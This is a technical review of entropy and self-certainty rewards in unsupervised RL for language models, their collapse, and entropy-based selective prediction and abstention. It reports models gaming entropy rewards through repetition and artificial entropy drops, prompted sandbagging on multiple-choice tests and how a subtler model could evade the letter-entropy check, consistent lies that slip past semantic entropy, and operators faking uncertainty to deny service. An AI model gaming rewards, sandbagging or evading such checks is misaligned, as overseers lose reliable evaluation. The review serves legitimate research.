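Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained models on 7,500 competition problems and measured their accuracy every 20 steps. They tried three related measures as the reward: mean token entropy, the average log-probability of the tokens in the response, and self-certainty, which measures how far each next-token distribution is from one in which every token is equally likely. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 with the token-entropy reward.

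| Training steps | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4% | 63.6% | 58.7% | 53.2% |
| 20 | 54.0% | 61.9% | 72.0% | 66.8% |
| 40 | collapsed | 52.4% | 74.8% | 68.0% |
| 60 | collapsed | collapsed | 72.2% | 70.0% |
| 80 | collapsed | collapsed | 70.2% | 67.2% |

"Collapsed" means training broke down, with huge updates and a sudden drop in response length. Zhang and colleagues describe a general pattern of gains until about step 20, followed by a decline that can take a model below its starting point. Qwen2.5-3B fits this pattern well, but Qwen3-1.7B was still far above its starting accuracy on this test at step 80. The larger Qwen3-4B improved from 59.1% to 78.8% on MATH500, but on the harder 2025 AIME problems it rose from 50.0% to 61.5% at step 20 and then fell to 30.8%. The AIME set is small, so the net drop from 50.0% amounts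 to only five or six problems.

Much of the early gain came from formatting. In one run, Qwen2.5-3B found the right answer to 291 of the MATH500 problems before training and 289 after 20 steps, but the number of right answers in the required format rose from 260 to 288. For step 40, the paper reports 235 right answers, but its breakdown by format adds up to 261, which also matches the 52.6% accuracy reported elsewhere. The paper probably swapped the totals for right and wrong answers. The model still got worse at finding answers, but the drop was about half the published one.

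Zhang and colleagues think that the reward first removes a model's excessive doubt and then its useful doubt. Words such as "but", "wait" and "check" tend to have high entropy, so avoiding them can increase a model's reward. With self-certainty as the reward, these words became about a third less frequent in Qwen3-1.7B's responses over 80 steps.

One problem was to find the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1. The correct answer is −13x + 3. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found this answer but kept questioning it until it ran out of space. After 40 steps of training on token entropy, it gave the right answer directly. After 80 steps, it added the x terms incorrectly, didn't check the sum, and answered −5x + 3.

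The instruction-tuned model in the table got worse from the first measurement on, as it did with the other two rewards. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its low starting entropy, 0.38 nats compared with 0.81 for the base model. They tested this by averaging the two models' parameters in different proportions. Mixtures with higher starting entropy generally improved more.

Starting entropy can't be the whole explanation. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used agreement among sampled answers as the reward and compared base models with fine-tuned ones from the same families. The base models started with higher entropy but collapsed sooner.

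All the models that improved with RENT were instruction-tuned too, which seems to contradict *No Free Lunch*. The amount of training data may partly explain the difference. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps, it remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 16-point gain on AIME with RENT came from training on 30 problems, while Zhang and colleagues used 7,500. He and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a few problems becomes more confident in those answers without changing much overall.

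### Strengthening the favorite answer

He and colleagues explain both the gains and the collapse by showing that rewards of this kind sharpen the model's existing preferences. Their main derivation is for a reward of 1 for the most common answer and 0 for any other. If p is the probability of the most common answer and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model, the best solution in each round is

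p_new = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose β is 1 and a model gives a wrong answer 45% of the time, the right answer 40% of the time, and other answers 15% of the time. Over three rounds, the probability of the wrong answer rises to 69%, 86% and then 94%, while the probability of the right answer falls to 4%. If the 45% answer had been right, the same process would have made the model 94% accurate. Real training shifts the probabilities in the same direction, but by less in each round.

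An entropy reward has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues point out that maximizing negative token entropy is the same as minimizing policy entropy. Ordinary RLVR often reduces entropy as a side effect, but here low entropy is the goal, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

In a more direct test, He and colleagues trained a model on one problem at a time, for 25 problems, rewarding it for the average log-probability of its response. Training changed whether the model's most likely answer was right for only three problems. For the other 22, the model became surer of the answer it already preferred. Training on problems where the model favored a wrong answer could still correct its answers to other problems, presumably because it already favored the right answers to those.

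The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) states two conditions for success. The model must already assign good solutions a useful share of the probability, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the kind of question it is learning from. Training can break the second condition even if it held at the start, because the model can learn to raise its confidence in ways unrelated to reasoning.

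One way a model can game an entropy reward is by repeating itself. If a 100-token solution has a mean entropy of 0.30 nats, adding 100 tokens of predictable repetition at 0.02 nats each lowers the mean to 0.16, which raises the reward without improving the solution. He et al. found that training on entropy rewards ended in this kind of repetition, while a reward based on the total probability of a response led to very short responses. They tuned the training settings for five rewards, but nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

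*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang et al., 2026) reports an extreme case in which self-certainty was the reward. Between steps 30 and 80, Qwen3-1.7B's average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5, while its accuracy on validation problems fell from 73.4% to zero. In another example, a model listing the divisors of 284 calculated that 284 / 2 = 142, then checked its list repeatedly without identifying 142 as missing. Its self-certainty was higher than it had been earlier in training.

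Lu and colleagues propose a stricter reward. They rank each response's tokens by certainty and compare responses at ten levels, from the most certain tokens to the least. One response beats another if it wins at eight or more levels, and it earns a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the others. At the end of training, Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy on 12 sets of questions was 45.3%, up from 39.2%. But its accuracy on the training problems fell from 75% to 71% late in the run, so the method may only delay the decline.

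### Can entropy still serve as a check afterwards?

An uncertainty check can fail in two ways. The model's confidence may rise on every answer, which makes old thresholds too lenient, or its confidence may become less reliable for ranking right answers above wrong ones.

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) found mainly the first problem in a model that repeatedly trained on its own outputs, without an entropy reward. Over five rounds, accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 56.7% and AUROC from 0.711 to 0.704, but the model kept only about 80% of its entropy in each round. At a temperature that had calibrated the original model, its average confidence ended up 4.9 percentage points above its accuracy. The paper proposes raising the temperature until average entropy returns to its original calibrated level. This requires no answer key, but it helps only if the ranking is still intact.

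Training may break the link between high entropy and wrong answers. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) tracked entropy at critical tokens while a model trained on an ordinary correctness reward. Entropy fell for all responses, but it fell faster for wrong ones, which ended up with lower entropy than right ones. A detector that treats high entropy as a warning would then rank the right responses as more suspect than the wrong ones. Training for correctness can also inflate confidence generally. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

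Rewarding low entropy gives a model a direct incentive to lower the entropy of wrong answers too, so the ranking is probably at greater risk. In the run that Lu et al. took to zero accuracy, the model had no right answers left to rank but was more confident than before. Developers who use entropy as a reward therefore need a separate test, which the model hasn't been trained to pass. The survey recommends measuring calibration and using external evaluation. He et al. prefer rewards from outside the model's own probabilities, such as those from running a program or checking a formal proof.

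### Looking for artificial drops in entropy

Rewarding falls in entropy instead of low entropy might avoid some of these problems. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, noticed that correct solutions had more frequent and deeper drops in token entropy than incorrect ones. They gave correct answers a bonus based on the score

Σ_t max(H_(t−1) − H_t − 0.01, 0) / log(T + 1)

where T is the number of tokens in the model's written reasoning. A wrong answer earns no bonus, however decisive it looks. The model is also free to be uncertain while it explores, since only the drops count.

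But a model could raise its entropy just to lower it again. Each drop from 0.5 to 0.1 nats adds 0.39 to the sum, even if the model only moves back and forth between the two levels. The researchers tested for this on school arithmetic with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They expected artificial cycles to increase both the number of times entropy changed direction and the ratio of total rises to total drops. Direction changes per response fell from 1,013 with ordinary GRPO to 683 after training with the bonus, and to 610 after a second phase that rewarded shorter responses. The ratio stayed close to 1.

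Neither result rules out artificial drops. The responses also became shorter, from 2,281 tokens to 1,612 and then 1,324, so the number of changes per 100 tokens stayed nearly the same, at about 44, 42 and 46. The ratio between total rises and total drops has to be close to 1 in any long response, because the totals differ only by the net change in entropy from start to end. That is a few nats at most, while the drops add up to hundreds. An artificial cycle adds the same amount to both totals, so the ratio would stay close to 1.

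Under the published settings, the model may also have had little to gain from extra drops. The reward for a correct answer is 1 plus 0.3 times the score, up to a maximum of 1.5. A response with 1,612 tokens reaches that maximum once its drops add up to about 12 nats, but the average total after the first phase was about 280 nats. Either nearly every correct answer earned the same maximum bonus, or the code differed from the published description.

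The full method averaged 66.1% accuracy on five sets of questions across four runs, compared with 64.2% for GRPO. The best protection against gaming is probably the rule that only correct answers get the bonus, which keeps the model from being rewarded for confident mistakes. The model could still add pointless changes in entropy to a correct solution.

### A lie can be as steady as the truth

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers disagree, so it can't detect a lie that the model tells every time. If a model always names Sydney as the capital of Australia, its semantic entropy is zero whether it is mistaken or has learned to deceive users.

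Lying can lower entropy. An honest model that is unsure between two answers might give one 70% of the time and the other 30%, for an entropy of 0.61 nats. A model that lies by always giving the same false answer has an entropy of zero. Lying raises entropy only if the lies vary, as when a model invents a different birth year for someone on each run. A model could also vary its answers deliberately to seem ignorant of something it knows, and its high entropy would then look like honest uncertainty.

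### When models were told to fail a test

Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, matters for safety because developers and governments use tests to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities. Two studies looked for signs of it in the entropy of the letters that models chose on multiple-choice questions. This letter entropy measures how evenly a model's choices are spread over the answer positions across a whole test, whereas semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers to one question vary. The studies divide the letter entropy by its maximum, so 1 means the model chose all ten letters equally often.

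*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) uses an idea from psychological tests for faked impairment. Someone who doesn't know the answers to ten-option questions should get about 10% right by guessing. A much lower score suggests that they recognize the right answers and avoid them. Cacioli told three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to perform like a much weaker model on 2,000 questions about physics, law, psychology and economics.

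No model scored significantly below 10% in any subject. Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini mostly ignored the instruction. Llama-3-8B did worse than usual, but largely by favoring certain positions, choosing E on 31.8% of questions and F on 26.1%. The entropy of its answer positions fell from 0.977 to 0.793, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 6.2 letters instead of 9.5.

The order of the options was fixed, so the model might have chosen E and F because of the options that appeared there. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) used the same questions but moved every option by a random number of places. Llama still favoured the same letters, choosing E for 51.2% of the questions in the original order and 49.9% after the options moved. Its accuracy was 72.1% when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when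 it was at A, compared with its normal accuracy of 38.0%.

With the options in their original order, the instruction to underperform reduced the entropy of Llama's answer positions from 0.972 to 0.681, equivalent to going from about 9.4 equally likely letters to 4.8. The fall was larger than in the first study, which used the same model and questions, so its size may depend on details of the setup. Cacioli had also planned a stricter test, which required Llama to keep the same letter on more than half of the questions after the options moved. It did so on only 37.3%. Llama's overall preference for certain positions was very stable, but the letter it chose for a particular question often changed.

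The other two models' entropy hardly moved, as expected, since they mostly ignored the instruction. But the first study also showed that they could avoid right answers. When Cacioli told them to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's accuracy on economics fell to 2.4%. A model that underperforms this way chooses by content rather than position. If the right answers are spread evenly over the ten letters and the model picks a random wrong option each time, its choices are also spread evenly, and the entropy stays close to 1.

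Cacioli therefore warns that a more capable model may not leave this trace, and that the method may become less useful as models grow more sophisticated. Only one model showed the effect clearly, and it had been explicitly told to do badly. The rate of false alarms is also unknown, because other unusual or high-pressure prompts might make an honest model favor certain letters. A sharp fall in the entropy of answer positions is a reason to investigate, but a normal value doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance.

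## Can a system use entropy to decide when not to answer?

In selective prediction, a system computes a risk score for each question and answers only if the score is no higher than a threshold. Otherwise it abstains, for instance by replying "I don't know" or passing the question to a person. The risk score can be semantic entropy or almost any other measure of uncertainty.

Developers choose the threshold using held-out questions with known answers. They judge it by coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold increases coverage and usually selective risk too. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve.

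### Why the error rate can stop falling

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 questions and computes the semantic entropy of each. Three possible thresholds give these results:

| Highest entropy accepted | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| 0.7 nats | 80 | 11 | 14% |
| No limit | 100 | 22 | 22% |

A developer who can tolerate a 15% error rate would set the threshold at 0.7 nats, and the system would answer 80 questions. But no threshold gives an error rate of 5%. The 60 questions with zero entropy all have the same score, so the system must answer all of them or none, and 6 of those 60 answers are wrong. Raising the threshold could bring the error rate below 10% only if the model were wrong less often on the added questions, and then higher entropy would indicate a more reliable answer. Researchers call this 10% minimum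 a risk floor.

In practice, the lowest error rate an entropy threshold can reach may be higher. Ma and colleagues found that 25% of Qwen3-8B's unanimous answers to English trivia questions were wrong, so a threshold could not have brought the error rate below about 25%.

### Missing a strict target

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA (trivia), BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exams). For each model and dataset, they set aside 150 questions to choose thresholds and another 150 to test them. They computed discrete semantic entropy from ten samples per question.

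Many of Qwen3 4B's trivia questions had zero entropy, and its answers to them included both right and wrong ones. Semantic entropy still had an AUROC of 0.844, partly because wrong answers with high entropy are easy to rank. Meeting a strict error target depends on separating right from wrong among the answers with the lowest entropy, which was impossible here using entropy alone because those answers all had the same score.

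Ministral 8B had the same difficulty with the biomedical questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.811, the highest of the four models on that set, but none of the entropy-based scores the researchers tried could bring the error rate below 15% unless the system refused nearly every question. When they tuned the threshold to a strict target, the error rate on the test questions stayed well above that target. The problem depends on the model, however. On trivia, semantic entropy alone brought Llama 3.2 3B's error rate below 15% at a useful level of coverage.

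### Adding a correctness probe

Phillips and colleagues added a correctness probe to separate answers with the same entropy. The probe is a simple classifier that predicts whether a model's answer will be right from its hidden state at the end of the prompt, so it can flag a question before the model writes anything. They trained it on the 700 remaining questions in each set, after marking the model's answers right or wrong. Unlike a semantic entropy probe, it needs an answer key for training.

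Qwen's zero-entropy trivia answers had a wide range of probe scores, and the wrong answers often had scores indicating higher risk. The researchers then used a second small classifier to combine the probe with semantic entropy.

| AUROC | Model's accuracy | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trivia** | | | | |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52% | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
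| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 72% | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |
| **Biomedical** | | | | |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 0.737 | 0.669 | 0.702 |
| Qwen3 4B | 40% | 0.717 | 0.709 | 0.722 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 36% | 0.777 | 0.746 | 0.761 |
| Ministral 8B | 50% | 0.811 | 0.759 | 0.791 |
| **Medical exams** | | | | |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22% | 0.688 | 0.642 | 0.666 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23% | 0.648 | 0.671 | 0.681 |
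| Gemma 3 4B | 17% | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.789 |
| Ministral 8B | 23% | 0.772 | 0.569 | 0.628 |

The detailed results for combining the probe with semantic entropy are more mixed than the broad improvement Phillips and colleagues describe. The combination raised AUROC over semantic entropy alone in five of the twelve cases and lowered it in seven. The researchers also measured the average gap between the target and actual error rates, for targets from 5% to 30%. Adding the probe narrowed this gap in five cases and widened it in seven. For Gemma on trivia, the gap fell from 21.5 percentage points to 5.7, but for Qwen on biomedical questions it grew from 19.7 to 38.9.

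The probe was more useful when combined with scores that take less compute. Combining it with the average log-probability of an answer or with a semantic entropy probe raised AUROC in 19 of 24 cases. The probe may have helped semantic entropy less because the researchers trained the combination on the same 700 questions as the probe. A probe looks more accurate on questions it was trained on, so the combination may have relied on it too heavily. The researchers acknowledge this bias but consider it mild.

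For Ministral on the biomedical questions, the combination had a slightly lower AUROC than semantic entropy but also a lower risk floor. A developer with a strict error target would therefore prefer the combination, despite its lower AUROC. But the difference is uncertain because the test sets were small. If a system answers 60 of 150 questions, an error rate of 5% means three mistakes.

Nearly every method failed on the medical exam questions. For Ministral, adding the probe widened the gap from 19.6 to 53.2 points. The models got at most 23% of these questions right, which left few correct answers to find and made the probe harder to calibrate. The scoring also exaggerates some failures, because it assigns the model's ordinary error rate to a system that refuses every question. Gemma's gap of 65.7 points with the probe is about what a system that never answers would get under this rule.

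### Guaranteeing an error rate

Phillips and colleagues chose the highest threshold at which the observed error rate met the target, without allowing for the chance that the held-out questions were unusually easy. Dong and Shinnou (2026) use a safer method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. They calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each threshold, then choose the highest threshold whose bound is within the target.

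The simpler of their two bounds is

R̂ + √(log(1/γ) / 2n)

where R̂ is the observed error rate, n is the number of accepted answers, and γ is the allowed chance that the bound is too low. The other, called Clopper–Pearson, is calculated exactly from the binomial distribution and is tighter. If 3 of 100 accepted answers are wrong and γ is 0.05, the simple bound is 15.2% and the exact one 7.6%, so neither can certify a 5% target. With 30 errors in 1,000 answers, the bounds fall to 6.9% and about 4%. Even if no accepted answer is wrong, certifying a 5% target takes at least 59 of them with the exact bound and 600 with the simple one.

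The method guarantees that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, either it finds no acceptable threshold or the error rate among answered questions is within the target. The guarantee holds for any risk score, including a random one. It assumes that the held-out questions and future questions come from the same distribution, and that the model and its settings stay the same. An "error" is whatever the marking method counts as one. For trivia, Dong and Shinnou marked an answer as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference was high enough. Hoche and colleagues found that such similarity scores can be high even when the key fact is wrong.

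The proof requires a list of thresholds fixed in advance and divides the allowed chance of failure among them. In their experiments, Dong and Shinnou instead tried every observed score as a threshold without dividing that chance, and their published algorithm keeps searching after a threshold fails. The formal guarantee therefore doesn't strictly cover the procedure they tested.

A guarantee on the error rate can't make a bad score useful. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 questions and at most 5% of the answers it gives may be wrong. Ignoring the safety margin, a score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would let the system answer 84 questions, 80 correctly and 4 incorrectly. With a random score, about 20% of the answers are wrong at every threshold, so the system can't answer anything. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a thesis on selective prediction,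 makes the general point that calibration alone can't fix errors in ranking.

Dong and Shinnou's trivia results with semantic entropy and the exact bound illustrate this. They repeated each test with 100 random splits of the questions.

| | Error rate when answering everything | Coverage, 10% target | Coverage, 5% target | Splits with no threshold, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 99.9% | 62.1% | 0 |
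| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 93.7% | 71.6% | 0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 11.6% | 89.1% | 56.7% | 0 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 11.8% | 92.9% | 67.0% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.5% | 83.3% | 39.0% | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 51.7% | 23.8% | 34 |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 56.7% | 29.9% | 99 |

Qwen2.5 14B was the most accurate model, but at the 5% error target it could answer fewer questions than Llama 3.1 8B, presumably because semantic entropy ranked its answers less well. OpenChat and Qwen2.5 7B were about equally accurate, but coverage was 67% for one and 39% for the other. For Vicuna 7B, the method almost always reported that a 5% error rate was unattainable, which is at least more useful than a threshold that misses its target unnoticed.

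### When the questions change

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the mix of questions changes. They used multiple-choice science questions and set a 10% error limit. The risk score was the negative log-probability of the chosen option, but token entropy gave almost identical results.

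A threshold chosen using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions did poorly on a set in which half the questions were hard. The error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials with Qwen3-4B and in 32% with Llama 3.1 8B, because the threshold was a compromise across the three levels of difficulty and was too lenient for hard questions. With a separate threshold for each level, the error rate never exceeded 10% in the trials of either model.

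In this test, "hard" meant that the model itself had been unsure, so the design might have caused the failure. When Salem and colleagues defined difficulty by another model's scores instead, a single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials, compared with 2% to 7% for separate thresholds.

A single threshold also exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of trials when the mix did not change, although the method allows only 5%. Much of the excess is probably measurement noise, because the error rate on the test half varies by chance about as much as the rate on the calibration half. With both sources of variation, a threshold with a true failure rate of 5% would appear to fail about 12% of the time.

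Separate thresholds don't guarantee that every group meets the limit at once, because each threshold has its own chance of failing. Salem and colleagues therefore divide the allowed chance of failure among the groups. Their system tries the threshold for a question's own group first and uses a broader group's threshold if necessary. The error rate never exceeded 10% in 500 trials with Qwen or Llama, but coverage fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen and from 70% to 48% for Llama. The remaining answers had an error rate of only about 2%, so the method reduced coverage far more than the limit required.

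A new prompt can also break the guarantee. When the researchers asked Qwen to reason step by step but kept the old threshold, the error rate rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. Choosing a new threshold lowered it to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. Errors in the calibration labels are less dangerous because they make the system answer less often. When 10% of the labels were flipped at random, coverage fell from 85% to 9%. Even flawless answers would then appear to have a 10% error rate, so almost no threshold could pass.

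When Salem and colleagues also tried a linear probe trained to predict correctness, the system could answer only 5% of the questions. They attribute this to poor calibration, but their method uses only the order of the scores, so it is more likely that the probe ranked too many wrong answers among those it rated safest. Together with the mixed results in the previous experiment, this suggests that developers should test a correctness probe on their own model before relying on it.

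### Training a model to abstain

A threshold on semantic entropy requires sampling several answers to every question. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) moved this sampling into the preparation of training data. They computed the semantic entropy of Llama 3 8B's answers to 2,000 questions from each of several datasets. If the entropy for a question was above a threshold, they replaced the model's answer with "I don't know the answer"; otherwise they kept it. They then fine-tuned the model on these examples, without needing to know which answers were right.

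To keep a model from scoring well by refusing nearly everything, they introduced the accuracy-engagement distance:

AED = √((I² + (D − C)²) / 2D²)

Here D is the number of questions, I the number of wrong answers and C the number of right ones. A lower score is better. A model that is right on 70% of the questions it answers scores 0.30 if it answers all 2,500 and 0.71 if it answers only ten.

The paper reports reductions of up to 30.1% in "hallucination rates", but this figure compares its AED with that of a rival method that made the model worse. For sentence-length answers, AED (lower is better) was 0.380 for the untrained model, 0.364 after training on semantic entropy and 0.521 with the rival method. Assuming the untrained model answered every question, replacing all its mistakes with refusals would have lowered its AED to 0.27, so training achieved about a seventh of the possible gain.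 AED improved more for short answers, falling from 0.467 to 0.428. The method also depends on how well the answers are grouped. With a weaker entailment model, AED for sentence-length answers rose to 0.411, which is worse than with no training.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compares training a model to abstain with training a separate judge of its answers, but doesn't test entropy. The scoring depends on a required confidence τ. A right answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one scores −τ, and abstaining scores zero, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above τ. At τ = 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85.

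They started with Qwen3-14B and tried four approaches. One stated the required confidence in the prompt. A filter used P(True), the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer was right, calibrated on 500 trivia questions. A learned selector was a copy of the model fine-tuned on 8,000 marked examples to recognize right answers. The last approach used reinforcement learning to teach the model to choose between answering and abstaining. The table gives averages for τ = 0.65 and τ = 0.85 and includes the best of four reinforcement learning variants.

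| | Trivia: coverage | Trivia: errors | Trivia: score | Google searches: coverage | Google searches: errors | Google searches: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

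On trivia, the learned selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors. Most of the extra coverage came at τ = 0.85, where the filter let through only two of 2,000 answers. The selector took less than two hours to train. The twelve reinforcement learning runs took almost 24 hours, and their results varied too much between random seeds to show a reliable benefit.

Reinforcement learning compares several responses to the same question. If they all attempt an answer, right ones score 1 more than wrong ones whatever the value of τ. The penalty then cancels out, and the model learns nothing about when to abstain.

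On real Google searches, every approach scored below zero, so a system that never answered would have done better. The selector still ranked answers well (an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.648 for the filter), but Terven and colleagues had calibrated it on trivia, and its probabilities were too high for the new questions. Part of the loss also came from the marking, which required an exact match with the reference answer. In a review of 150 responses, 40 that had been marked wrong were right. After these corrections, the selector's score was −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether answering helped or hurt.

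A model fine-tuned to abstain has a fixed level of caution, unless its training covered different levels, as it did in Terven and colleagues' work. A developer who uses a separate filter or selector can change the threshold at any time and recalibrate it when the questions or prompts change.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that models guess partly because of how developers test them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing always gives a higher expected score. An earlier version of the argument, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), found that only one of ten influential benchmarks gave any credit for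 expressing uncertainty.

On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks should penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses L points, the expected score from answering is p − L(1 − p), where p is the chance of being right. This is positive only if p is above L / (1 + L), so with penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points, answering is worthwhile only above 50%, 75% and 90% confidence, respectively.

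Earlier experiments by Terven and colleagues support the argument, at least for training rewards. They trained one version of Qwen3-14B with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for both errors and abstentions, and another that lost points for errors. On the score that penalizes errors, the version trained without a penalty averaged −0.133 on trivia, and the version trained with one averaged 0.034. It is harder to show that benchmark scores influence developers in the same way, because developers also consider many other things when they choose a model.

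Telling a model that wrong answers will be penalized isn't enough to make it cautious. Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models of late 2025 the SimpleQA questions with the penalty stated. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four gave so many wrong answers that they would have scored higher by never answering. The researchers also acknowledge that users rarely say how confident they want a model to be.

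### What refusals cost

The same study tested a check in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. This is the smallest possible entropy check, since the semantic entropy of two answers is zero if they agree and 0.69 nats if they don't. The figures below come from the published scores on the original questions, which did not mention a penalty. Rounding may shift them by a point or two.

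| | Right answers lost per 100 questions | Errors avoided per 100 questions | Error rate among answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 19 | 28%, 13% |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 30 | 47%, 25% |
| Grok 4 | 13 | 32 | 49%, 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 10 | 45%, 37% |

The check reduced every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it avoided between two and four errors for each right answer lost, so it is worth using with all four models if a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a right answer does good. Kalai and colleagues point out that the balance between harm and good depends on the question, since an invented meaning for an acronym matters less than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator.

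A stricter rule can lose many more right answers. When Salem and colleagues replaced a single threshold with their guarantee for every group, Qwen3-4B lost about 32 right answers per 100 questions and avoided only about 5 errors. That would make sense only if an error were more than six times as bad as a right answer is good, or if protecting each group mattered in itself. The two studies used different models and questions, but the pattern fits a risk–coverage curve, where the first refusals remove mostly wrong answers and later ones remove more and more right answers.

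OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. This is true of a model that knows when it is likely to be wrong, but after the two-answer check, between 13% and 37% of the remaining answers were still wrong, even though the model had judged each of them consistent with a second attempt. More samples would catch some of these errors, but a system that had to avoid all of them would also have to refuse many questions it could answer.

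An operator can also use uncertainty as a pretext for refusing to answer. Rabanser shows that someone who controls a model can make it artificially uncertain about chosen inputs, and so deny service to certain people while overall accuracy stays high. The proposed defense combines calibration audits, which compare a model's confidence with its accuracy, and cryptographic proof that the operator ran the audited model. If a model reports 60% confidence for a group of people but is right about them 95% of the time, the operator may have lowered its confidence to deny them service.
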